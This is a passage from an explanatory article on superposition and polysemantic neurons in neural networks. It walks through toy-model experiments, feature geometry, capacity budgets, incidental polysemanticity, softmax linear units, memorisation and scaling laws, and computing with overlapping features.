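Each input is a list x of n numbers, one for each feature. A number is zero, which means the feature is absent, with probability S, called the sparsity. Otherwise it is a random value between 0 and 1. When S is 0.9, each feature is present in a tenth of inputs. We can think of x as the activations of an imaginary larger network with a separate neuron for every feature.

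The network compresses x into a list h of m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then produces a reconstruction, x′:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

As before, the columns of W are the features' directions, so multiplying by Wᵀ takes the dot product of h with every direction. Training adjusts W and the biases b to reduce the squared error, weighted by each feature's importance I and added up over all features and inputs:

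L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The data imitate three properties that Elhage and colleagues expected real features to have. First, each feature is usually absent, since most parts of a photograph don't contain a dog's head and most words don't refer to Martin Luther King. Second, there are far more features than neurons, because a language model could benefit from representing every person ever mentioned in writing. Third, some features matter more than others. For a network that has to tell dog breeds apart, a floppy-ear detector is very useful, while many other detectors would hardly improve its score.

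The network uses the same weights to compress and to reconstruct, so it is clear which direction belongs to each feature. The forum post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains why this is reasonable. If all the directions were perpendicular and had length 1, Wᵀ would restore x exactly, so it should work fairly well when they are nearly perpendicular. Sharing the weights isn't essential, though. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained versions with separate weights for the two steps, and these also stored more features than they had dimensions.

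A positive bias lets the network output the average value of a feature it drops, instead of zero, while a negative bias can remove small amounts of interference from a feature it stores. The model includes a ReLU because real networks normally apply a nonlinear function when they use a feature.

The compressed layer h has no ReLU, so it has no privileged basis and resembles a transformer's residual stream more than a layer of neurons. This basic version can therefore test whether a network will store more features than it has dimensions, but not whether neurons become polysemantic.

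### Why the linear version doesn't use superposition

Without the ReLU, the network behaves like principal component analysis, a standard method that summarises data by keeping the directions in which they vary most. It gives the m most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. For a slightly simplified linear model, the loss is proportional to

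Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where |Wᵢ| is the length of a feature's direction and the second sum covers every pair of different features, in both orders. The first sum is the cost of failing to represent features, and the second is the cost of interference.

Suppose there are two features of importance 1 and only one dimension, so each feature's direction is a single number, its weight. With weights of 1 and 0, the network drops the second feature and the loss is 1 + 0 = 1. With weights of 1 and −1, it represents both features, but the loss is 0 + 2 = 2. Intermediate weights, such as 0.71 and −0.71, give a loss of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. No choice of weights gives a loss below 1, so the linear network gains nothing from overlapping features.

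With weights of 1 and −1, the ReLU turns the negative reading of an absent feature into 0, so negative interference causes no error when only one feature is present. If features are rare enough, almost every input contains at most one, and these inputs largely determine the best weights.

### What happened as features became rarer

Elhage and colleagues first trained the network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three, as a linear network would. At 80% sparsity, it stored the four most important features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% sparsity, it stored all five in the pentagon described earlier.

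They then tried 20 features in five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. With dense features, the network again kept the five most important. As sparsity rose, it began to store less important features in opposed pairs, while the most important ones kept their own dimensions. At high sparsity, every feature was in superposition, and the network used negative biases to remove positive interference. A run with 80 features in 20 dimensions showed a similar pattern.

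Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced many of the experiments and published comments alongside the paper, so the results don't seem to come from a mistake in the code. However, Redwood found that the conditions for superposition looked quite different with other activation functions.

### Two features in one dimension

To see when superposition begins, Elhage and colleagues studied the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and how often the features were present. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the rest. The network represented only the first feature, only the second, or both in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp.

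We can calculate one of these boundaries by hand. Suppose both features have importance 1, and each is present with probability p, independently of the other. When a feature is present, its strength is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

If the network drops one feature and always outputs its average value, the expected squared error is the feature's variance. The average of x is p/2 and the average of x² is p/3, so the cost is

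p/3 − (p/2)² = p/3 − p²/4

The other feature has the dimension to itself and costs nothing.

If the network instead stores the features with weights of 1 and −1 and no bias, it makes no error unless both are present. Suppose their strengths are then 0.7 and 0.4. The compressed value is 0.3, so the network outputs 0.3 and 0, and each output is wrong by 0.4, the smaller of the two strengths. The average square of the smaller of two such random numbers is 1/6. With two errors of this size, and a probability of p² that both features are present, the cost is

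p² × 2 × 1/6 = p²/3

Storing both features is better when p²/3 is less than p/3 − p²/4, or when p is below 4/7 (about 0.57). At p = 0.9, the loss is 0.098 if the network drops a feature and 0.27 if it stores both. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.031 if it drops one and 0.003 if it stores both.

The threshold also depends on the features' relative importance. If the second feature has importance I < 1, the same calculation gives a threshold of 4I/(2 + 5I), which is 0.16 when the second feature is a tenth as important as the first. The features have to be rarer because the interference also damages the more important feature.

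At the threshold, the better weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. Each solution's loss changes smoothly with p, but the better solution switches abruptly where the two loss curves cross.

The weights in these solutions were set by hand, though, and training could find better ones. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case of two features and one dimension for a network without biases. The best weights were often similar to the hand-set ones but not equal to them, and some of the changes that look abrupt in the simple theory were gradual. McGrath also found a solution the theory left out. When both features are common and important, the network may give both a weight of about 0.71 and output half their sum for each. The loss is then p/3 − p²/4, the same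 as when dropping one feature with the help of a bias, so it makes sense that a network without biases would use this solution.

In large networks, the transition is gradual in another way. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the model on 10,000 equally important features, of which about 50 were present at a time. When h had few dimensions, the network represented some features well and almost ignored the rest, although nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Each feature was still more or less either represented or ignored as the researchers added dimensions, but the share of represented features rose continuously to 100%.

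Guo and colleagues calculated that the number of dimensions needed to represent all n features grows roughly as k log(n/k), where k is the average number of features present. Compressed sensing gives the same formula for recovering sparse vectors. Even with fewer dimensions than this, their networks always represented more features than they had dimensions.

### Fractions of a dimension

When two features share one dimension, each gets half of it. Elhage and colleagues extended this idea to any arrangement by defining the dimensionality of feature i as

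Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and the sum includes the feature itself. The top of the fraction measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the bottom measures how many features share its direction. If a feature's direction has length 1 and is perpendicular to all others, its dimensionality is 1. In an opposed pair, each feature's dimensionality is 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle, where each feature has a dot product of −1/2 with each of the other two, it is 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

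To see which values occur, the researchers trained networks on 400 equally important features with 30 dimensions, at many levels of sparsity. The dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a regular shape:

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
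| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

In a regular shape every feature gets an equal share of the dimensions, so the fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem, which is to find how electrons that repel one another would arrange themselves on a sphere. Interference between features acts like the repulsion, except that negative interference often does not increase the loss.

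This exception helps explain why the networks used opposed pairs over a wide range of sparsity. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can be arranged so that no two have a positive dot product, and m opposed pairs reach this limit. A network that stores more than two features per dimension therefore has some positive interference, as in the pentagon.

Some shapes consist of smaller ones. Five electrons on a sphere form two pyramids joined at a triangular base. Elhage and colleagues found that five features in this arrangement have dimensionalities of 2/3 at the base and 1/2 at the tips, rather than the 3/5 each would have if they shared three dimensions equally. The base lies in a plane and the tips are an opposed pair perpendicular to it, so the two groups don't interfere with each other.

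In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) found a more general reason for this kind of separation. They trained 3,200 toy networks on 1,024 features, with between 16 and 512 dimensions, and found that the features' dimensionalities in each network added up to roughly the network's number of dimensions. They proved that if the sum exactly equals the number of dimensions, the features must divide into groups in mutually perpendicular spaces, with each group spread evenly over its own space. The match was slightly worse at high sparsity, and they confirmed the match only in toy models.

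The theorem allows one of these groups to contain thousands of features, and in large networks the small shapes may not matter. Cowsik and colleagues studied networks with up to 8,192 equally common features. The dot products between different features looked like random noise, and because the total interference on each feature was the sum of many small contributions, its distribution approached a bell curve. When the researchers replaced the trained weights with artificial ones that had the same overall statistics but a completely different pattern, the loss was essentially the same, so the exact angle between two features has almost no effect on performance in such a network.

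Elhage and colleagues suspected from the beginning that the geometry might be partly peculiar to their model, writing that it seemed in some ways "too elegant to be true". The geometry also depends on the features being identical. When they made one feature of a pentagon more common, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer, and once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the network dropped it and arranged the other four in two opposed pairs. More features fit when all of them are rare, but a feature that is much rarer than the others may not be worth storing.

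### Features that occur together

Real features aren't independent. Fur, ears and eyes tend to appear together in photographs, while other features almost never do. Elhage and colleagues imitated this with sets of features that were always present or absent together, and sets in which only one feature could be present at a time.

The case of two features in one dimension shows why this matters. Suppose each feature is still present with probability p, but the two now always occur together or never do. The strengths remain unrelated when both are present. The costs are then:

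| Strategy | Independent features | Never together | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop one and output its average | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 − p²/4 |
| Store them as opposites | p²/3 | 0 | p/3 |
| Store their sum and output half of it for each | p/3 − p²/4 | p/3 | p/12 |

Features that never occur together can share a dimension without loss if they point in opposite directions. This arrangement should never be used for features that always occur together, because they would cancel each other every time. If those features have to share a dimension, it is best to store their sum.

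The trained networks broadly followed this pattern. With two pairs of features and two dimensions, the networks made the features in each pair perpendicular if they always occurred together and opposite if they never did. With three pairs that always occurred together, the networks couldn't make every pair perpendicular, so they placed the two features of each pair side by side in a hexagon. This worked when each feature was present in less than about 5% of inputs. As features became more common, the pairs merged one after another into single directions representing their sums, until the solution was the same as that of principal component analysis.

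In a network with two sets of ten features and only ten dimensions, the features within each set had almost perpendicular directions, but these overlapped with the directions of features in the other set. A researcher who tested such a network only on inputs with features from one set would see little superposition and could conclude that it had none.

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of network on real text. Their features were 10,000 common words, and each input recorded which of these words appeared in a passage from Wikipedia. The researchers still knew what the features were, but the correlations between them came from real language.

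Some interference was useful. "December" partly activated "Christmas", which helped the network reconstruct "Christmas" in passages that contained both words. The network reconstructed "Beatles" better in 81% of the passages containing it than when it was the only word in the input. A negative bias and the ReLU prevented most false detections in passages about similar subjects.

The arrangement of features also looked quite different from pentagons and tetrahedra. Related words formed clusters, especially in networks with few dimensions, and the months of the year formed a circle because neighbouring months often appear in the same passages. With more dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared. These results support the claim that a network will store more features than it has dimensions, but they contradict the idea that it always arranges them to keep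 overlaps small.

### Jumps during training

In some toy networks, features also moved abruptly from one arrangement to another during training. Elhage and colleagues followed one network in which all features ended up in opposed pairs. The features' dimensionalities hardly changed for long periods, then several switched values at almost the same time, and the loss fell suddenly at each switch. They suspected that the smooth decline in loss seen in large networks might consist of many small jumps of this kind.

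In another experiment, they used six features in three dimensions, divided into two sets of three. The features within each set always occurred together. The network first learned something close to the linear solution, then rearranged its features in a few distinct steps. It usually finished with an octahedron, in which each feature was opposite one from the other set.

McGrath's calculation suggests why the jumps happen. Even with two features and one dimension, the loss can have two separate low points, so training may stay near one before it reaches the other. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) lists the known jumps for six features in two dimensions. Each jump led to a solution with a lower loss but a higher learning coefficient, a measure of how complex a solution is.

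Networks can also get stuck in a worse arrangement. To study the pentagon, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the version with the lowest loss. Engineers usually train a real network only once, so it may not have found the best way to store its features.

### From the toy model to real networks

The toy model proves that ordinary training can produce superposition. It rules out, as general rules, two objections that were still possible before 2022, that networks can't learn superposition and that the interference always outweighs the benefit. It doesn't settle how much superposition a real network has, which depends on how closely that network resembles the toy model.

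Sparsity is the most plausible of the model's assumptions. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people with only a modest public presence, including several members of their own team, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens. Features for such people would almost never interfere with each other. The assumption of independence is clearly false, but the experiments with Wikipedia text suggest that features still overlap without it, though in a different way.

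The assumption that there is a definite list of features is harder to justify. In the toy model, the researchers write this list themselves and train the network to reconstruct each feature separately, so the experiment can't test whether a real network's activations consist of such features. If Cammarata is right about the V-shape neuron, for example, what looked like separate features for cats and cars was a single feature.

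Real networks also have a different task. They have to produce a label or predict a token rather than reconstruct their inputs, so they can discard or merge anything that doesn't help. A classifier that gives cars and lorries the same label could treat them as one feature without losing accuracy, whereas the toy network's reconstruction error would rise if it confused them. The residual stream is probably the closest parallel to the toy model, because it has to preserve information for later layers. But those layers can clean up interference over several steps, while the toy network has only one.

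How much superposition a network uses depends on how it is trained, as well as on the sparsity and importance of its features. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks a network's weights during training. With strong weight decay, toy networks trained on data with 1,000 features represented only about as many features as they had dimensions. When the researchers reversed the setting, so that it pushed the feature directions towards length 1, the networks represented nearly all the features.

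Liu and colleagues also compared the toy model with four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the directions the models use to score possible next tokens. In the toy model, when superposition is strong, doubling the number of dimensions halves both the average squared overlap between directions and the loss. The language models' overlaps roughly followed this rule. The part of their loss that depends on width was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions raised to the power 0.91, whereas the toy model predicts a power of 1.

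This is good evidence that tokens overlap in language models, which was already almost certain because these models have many more tokens than dimensions. Random directions would also produce overlaps that halve in this way, so we can learn little from the pattern about what training has done. Tokens are also the one kind of feature for which researchers already have a complete list, and the comparison doesn't show whether the same models store a huge number of more abstract features.

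To model layers of neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a second ReLU, on the compressed layer. With ten features and five neurons, common features each got their own neuron. As the features became rarer, more neurons responded to several features, until each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons. The researchers considered this version unsatisfactory because training produced networks that bypassed the extra ReLU wherever possible. They therefore also trained networks to compute absolute values, which requires the extra ReLU, and found a similar shift towards polysemantic neurons.

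They argued that this matches what researchers see in real networks. InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than the edges that early layers detect. In transformers, neurons in the first MLP layer are often extremely polysemantic, which may be because they have to distinguish rare, very specific cases, such as the word "die" in English and in German.

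But researchers knew about these patterns before they built the toy model, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 has since made the first example less convincing, because the features in its legible last layer should have been about as rare as those in the original.

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons to carry over to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometry and the jumps during training. In the toy model, they could calculate when superposition would help because they had chosen how common and important each feature was. They listed estimating these quantities in real models as an open problem, and suggested that it might require training models of many sizes and inferring the quantities from their losses.

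## Why a neuron mixes features: scarce capacity and other causes

The standard explanation of polysemantic neurons has three premises. A network could use more features than it has neurons, each feature is rare, and sharing neurons raises the loss only slightly when features are rare. Since training lowers the loss, it should produce neurons that several features share. Elhage and colleagues describe the result as a small network that noisily simulates a much larger one, in which every feature has its own neuron.

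### Testing the premises

Language probably has more useful features than a network has neurons, but a network doesn't have to store them all. In the toy networks of Guo and colleagues, leaving a feature out increased the network's loss roughly in proportion to how often the feature occurred. When the researchers made some features much more common than others, the networks tended to drop the rare ones.

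A network can also merge related features, as InceptionV1 did when Cammarata cut one of its layers to ten neurons. So a shortage of neurons can apparently lead to broader features instead of neurons with unrelated meanings, a possibility the standard argument omits.

Specific features may be rare, but general ones, such as the text being in English, are common. The loss from sharing dimensions depends on how many features are present at once. In the wide toy networks of Guo and colleagues, doubling that number doubled the loss from leaving features out but nearly quadrupled the loss from interference. With 10,000 features and 1,000 dimensions, their approximate formula puts the loss from interference at about 13% of the loss from leaving out every feature if 50 features are present, and 23% if 100 are. With only 100 dimensions and 50 features present, storing every feature would produce a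 higher loss than storing none.

Even when all three premises hold, training may not produce shared neurons. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim in which 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. When the researchers trained the network on squared error, it handled only half of them. When they instead raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily, each neuron served 10 to 12 features. So whether neurons share features also depends on how the loss weighs a few large errors against many small ones.

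### Capacity as a budget

In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) recast the standard argument as a problem of dividing limited capacity among features. A feature's capacity is the share of a dimension it gets, the same quantity as its dimensionality in the 2022 toy model. The capacities in a layer can't add up to more than its number of dimensions, so once they reach that limit, one feature can gain capacity only if another loses some.

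The loss is lowest when moving capacity from one feature to another would not reduce it. All features that share dimensions must then have the same marginal benefit, which is the amount by which a little more capacity would lower the loss. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal benefit is above this common level even at a capacity of 1, and no capacity if its marginal benefit is below that level even at a capacity of 0.

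Features share dimensions only if returns diminish, meaning that each increase in a feature's capacity helps less than the last. If returns increase, the network can always do better by moving more capacity from one feature to another, until one has a whole dimension or the other has none.

To calculate the returns, Scherlis and colleagues used a network whose neurons square their totals. Its task is to output v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where the x's are the strengths of the features, which can be positive or negative, and the v's are their importances. Suppose that two features have importance 1 and share a neuron, with a weight of 1 each. The neuron outputs

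(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂

The first two terms are correct, and the last is interference, which is zero unless both features are present.

In this model, returns diminish only if the features have a kurtosis above 3. For a quantity x that averages zero, kurtosis is the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x². It is high for quantities that are usually zero but occasionally large. If a feature is 0 when absent and equally likely to be +1 or −1 when present, its kurtosis is 1/p, where p is the probability that it is present. Such features can therefore share dimensions only if each is present in less than a third of inputs.

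Suppose a network has two dimensions for four of these features, with importances of 10, 5, 3 and 1. If each feature is present in a tenth of inputs, the formula of Scherlis and colleagues gives them capacities of 1, 0.70, 0.30 and 0. The most important feature has its own dimension, the next two share the other, and the network does not represent the last. If each is present in half of inputs, the capacities are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Small networks that the researchers trained with other activation functions broadly followed the same pattern.

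A capacity of 1 doesn't guarantee a monosemantic neuron, though. This network's output depends only on the sum of the squared totals, so rotating the whole layer leaves the output unchanged but can spread perpendicular features over the same neurons. Scherlis and colleagues mention such rotation as another cause of polysemanticity but didn't study it.

### Mixing by chance

Lecomte and colleagues (2023), in *Incidental polysemanticity*, showed that neurons can mix features even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. They trained toy networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden neurons. The networks resembled the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but had no biases, and each training input contained exactly one feature. The researchers also added a penalty on the total absolute value of the hidden activations, which favours representing each feature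 with few neurons.

Before training, each feature has a small random weight to every neuron. Training enlarges these weights in proportion to their size, while the penalty shrinks them all by the same amount. If a step adds 10% and subtracts 0.02, a weight of 0.3 grows to 0.31, but a weight of 0.1 falls to 0.09. The gap widens until only one neuron represents the feature.

Two features sometimes start with their largest weights on the same neuron. If the weights have the same sign, each feature makes the other seem present, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features form an opposed pair, as in the 2022 toy model, and training does not push them apart.

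With n features and m neurons, there are about n²/2 pairs of features. The chance that a pair starts on the same neuron is 1/m, and half of those pairs have opposite signs. The expected number of mixed neurons is therefore about

n²/(4m)

This formula gives 64 mixed neurons in a layer of 256 and four in a layer of 4,096. The trained networks followed it fairly closely. If mixing came only from a shortage of neurons, these networks would have had none. The formula also implies that adding neurons is a poor remedy, because with 10,000 features it would take 25 million neurons to bring the expected number of mixed ones down to one.

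The result relies on features never occurring together. A commenter on the post predicted that mixed neurons would become much rarer or disappear if they did. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the assumption matters but thought it fairly realistic, because most unrelated features rarely occur together. The hidden neurons also had no ReLU of their own. A ReLU neuron couldn't use negative activations for a second feature, though the neurons in some recent language models could.

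Engineers seldom use this penalty, but other things can have a similar effect. *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper that grew out of *Incidental polysemanticity*, reports that noise in the neurons also produces mixing by chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a hypothesis about dropout, a training method that silences random neurons at each step. Dropout favours storing each feature in several neurons in case some are silenced, so each neuron may end up helping to represent several features.

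### Softmax linear units

If a shortage of neurons causes mixing, preventing it should make a network perform worse. Anthropic researchers tried this with language models in June 2022, three months before *Toy Models*. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with one they called SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax function turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting by far the largest shares. SoLU multiplies each neuron's total by its share, so strongly active neurons suppress weaker ones. In a layer of four neurons, totals of (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), while (2, 2, 2, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Both original vectors have length 4. A feature with its own neuron keeps 95% of its length, while one spread over all four keeps only a quarter, which favors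 aligning features with neurons during training.

The neurons seemed much easier to interpret, but the models performed only as well as ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard spread. This restored performance to about the level of ordinary models, at sizes up to 64 layers and 50 billion parameters.

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers examined 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from each matching ordinary model, without knowing which was which. They looked for a minute or two at the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, and counted the neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% in ordinary models to about 60% in SoLU models. In the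 64-layer model, it rose only from 33% to 42%. In a 16-layer model, LayerNorm without SoLU produced about half the gain.

The neurons the group could interpret with SoLU included one for text in base64, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, and one for numbers that count people but not other things. Before SoLU, the group had made almost no progress on neurons in early layers.

However, LayerNorm may also have allowed features to mix again. It enlarges activations that are small overall, including those that SoLU shrank because a feature was spread over many neurons. The researchers examined the activations before LayerNorm, while later layers received them after it. A feature could therefore be almost invisible to the researchers and still affect the model's output. Elhage and colleagues found some evidence of such hidden features, and warned that SoLU might make these features even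 harder to interpret.

"Softmax Linear Units" presents its results as moderate evidence for superposition, partly because SoLU hurt performance until the researchers added LayerNorm. But SoLU also changes the scale of the activations, which can make a network harder to train whether or not it has too few neurons. The researchers originally added LayerNorm to fix that problem, so the loss and recovery of performance don't clearly show that superposition was the cause.

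Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure as well. A neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several others when it fires weakly, so an architecture that favours large, clear activations can improve the score without removing the weaker meanings. The experiment still shows that architecture can greatly change how legible neurons look with almost no loss of performance, as Cammarata's results from retraining InceptionV1 also suggest. But anyone designing a legible network has to check everything that later layers receive, not just the activations that the design makes easy to read.

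### When training examples become features

In the standard argument, features are properties of the world, but a network can also have features for training examples it has memorised. Using a separate neuron for each memorised example would be very wasteful. Superposition suits memorisation well because each example is extremely rare and no two are present at the same time.

Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* by training the toy model on a limited number of examples. The model had to represent 10,000 features in only two dimensions. Each example contained about ten features, and they scaled all examples to the same length.

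With few examples, the networks stored the examples as if they were features. The compressed examples formed a regular polygon with one corner for each example, while the feature directions looked disordered. With many examples, the networks stored five of the real features as a pentagon and largely left out the other 9,995. As the number of examples grew between these extremes, the loss on new data got worse before it improved, a pattern known as double descent.

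Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the pattern, though his networks needed about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000 to switch to real features. He found that changing the weight decay did not affect the switch, but changing how often features occurred did. The networks began to learn real features once each feature had appeared in the data about ten times. This rule worked less well in networks with more dimensions.

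In another test, Jermyn repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000. The network stored it alongside four real features, in the place where the fifth would normally have been. If language models behave similarly, a neuron could respond both to a general property and to a particular passage that appeared often in the training text, even though the two have no meaning in common.

### Superposition and scaling laws

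Neural scaling laws describe how language models improve predictably as they grow. Liu and colleagues used the toy model to predict how much widening a network should improve it, with and without strong superposition.

Without superposition, a network with m dimensions stores the m most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss is then proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features. Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1. If there are far more features than dimensions, the loss is roughly proportional to

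1/m^(α−1)

With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%. With strong superposition, the loss comes from interference instead, and doubling the width halves the loss. In the toy model, this held for many frequency distributions, but the loss fell faster, roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)), when α was above about 1.5.

Token frequencies follow this kind of law with α close to 1, so the two cases lead to very different predictions for language models. Without superposition, extra width should hardly reduce the loss, while with strong superposition, the part of the loss that depends on width should be inversely proportional to it, which means an exponent of 1. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 in four families of models and estimated 0.88 for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, both much closer to the second prediction.

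However, superposition isn't the only possible reason for an exponent near 1. Liu and colleagues cite another toy model with the same exponent, in which many parts of a network do the same task and their independent errors average out. They think this model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary. Wider language models also tend to have more layers, so part of the gain may come from extra computation. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the loss fell as 1/m only in networks wide enough to represent all the features. Extra width helped much less in narrower networks.

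Shi and colleagues point out that Liu and colleagues measured overlap only at the model's final step, so the measurements don't show why the loss falls in the rest of the network. Since that step reads the residual stream, they also provide no evidence about whether neurons are polysemantic.

### Telling the causes apart

Before looking for a cause, a researcher has to check that the neuron really mixes features. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that earlier studies didn't check whether the texts that activate a neuron share a word. A neuron that fires for river banks and savings banks, for example, may simply detect the word "bank". Replacing the word with "shore" in one text and "lender" in the other would test this. Searching the training data could show whether one of the neuron's apparent meanings is a passage the network has memorised.

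If the mixing is real, the main explanations make different predictions:

| Cause | If the layer is wider but the features are the same | If training separates the features without adding neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons | Mixing can disappear once there are as many neurons as features | The loss rises |
| Chance at the start of training | Doubling the width halves the number of mixed neurons, but some remain | The loss hardly changes |
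| Rotated directions | Mixing continues | The loss hardly changes |

The prediction about width is hard to test in a real network. A wider network may also learn features that the narrower one left out, so mixing could continue even if a shortage of neurons caused it. Lecomte and colleagues suggest a way to undo mixing that arose by chance: duplicate a mixed neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise and continue training. Each copy might then specialise in one feature. But this adds a neuron, so it could also work if the mixing came from a shortage of neurons.

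Separating the features without adding neurons is a better test, if the method doesn't otherwise harm training the way SoLU may have. The result would also show how much performance a fully legible network would lose, which *What Causes Polysemanticity?* recommends measuring.

Comparing several networks trained from different random weights can help to show whether the features that share a neuron have something in common. If a neuron responds to cats and cars because it detects a V shape found in both, cats and cars should share a neuron in network after network. If they share a neuron by chance, or because there are too few neurons, the combinations should vary. If the cause is too few neurons, the most important features should also have their own dimensions, whereas chance should affect important and unimportant features alike.

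Lecomte and colleagues left open whether the final weights are enough to tell mixing by chance from mixing caused by a shortage of neurons. Copies of the network saved during training would provide more evidence. If chance was the cause, both features should in most cases have started with unusually large weights to the neuron, whereas recursive generalization would have added the features one after the other.

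## Computing with overlapping features and the cost of interference

Superposition in the residual stream stores features that earlier layers have already computed. If those layers have detected that a text is in French and about cooking, the overlapping directions only have to keep those features readable for later layers. An MLP layer's task is harder because it has to compute new features, such as "this is a French recipe". *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes representational superposition, which is storage, from computational superposition. A layer computes in superposition if, on sparse inputs, it computes more nonlinear functions than it has neurons.

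### Absolute values with too few neurons

In their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compute the absolute value of every feature in a list. Each feature was usually absent and otherwise had a random value between −1 and 1, so 0.7 and −0.7 should both give 0.7. A single ReLU neuron that reads x can't do this, because its output changes in only one direction as x increases, while |x| falls and then rises. Two neurons can:

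|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

With three features and six neurons, the trained network used this arrangement. The researchers then gave 100 features of declining importance to a network with 40 neurons, enough for 20 features at two neurons each. When each feature was present in 30% of inputs or more, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons served more than one, and at 0.1% all of them were highly polysemantic. At intermediate frequencies, many neurons had one main feature with a large weight and several others with small weights, so they would look monosemantic at their strongest activations.

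Suppose two features share a neuron, which handles positive values of feature A and negative values of feature B. With equal weights, the neuron computes ReLU(A − B) and sends the result to both outputs. When A is 1 and B is absent, B's output is wrongly 1. The same error occurs in A's output when B is −1 and A is absent.

The trained network used unequal weights instead, as in ReLU(2A − ½B), with output weights of ½ for A and 2 for B. If B is −1 and A is absent, the activation is ½. B's output is then 1, which is correct, and A's is ¼, which is close to the correct value of 0. But if A is 1 and B is absent, the activation is 2. A's output is then correct, but B's is 4 when it should be 0. A second neuron, which fires when A is positive, cancels this large error through a strong negative weight to B's output. If it subtracts 5, the total is −1, and a ReLU at the output turns that into 0.

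The network may now miss B when both features are present, but this rarely happens if they are sparse. The arrangement saves neurons only if at least one of the two neurons also serves other features. Elhage and colleagues traced this arrangement in one small network, where it explained most but not all of the unusual weights.

### What a simulated larger network would require

Experiments like this one led Elhage and colleagues to hypothesize that real networks may be noisily simulating much larger, sparser ones. If so, researchers could try to recover the larger network and interpret that instead.

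This claim is much stronger than the claim that networks store more features than they have dimensions. For it to hold, a real network must have a definite set of features, most of them absent on any given input. Its layers must compute many new features with few neurons, without errors growing as each layer builds on the last. Training must find weights that do this. Later layers must also use the results, since otherwise the neurons of the imagined larger network wouldn't be connected to anything.

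### How much a layer can compute

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel et al., 2024) studies a layer that must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are present. If features are either 0 or 1, one neuron can do this for one pair by computing ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). With 1,000 features, using a separate neuron for each pair would take 499,500 neurons.

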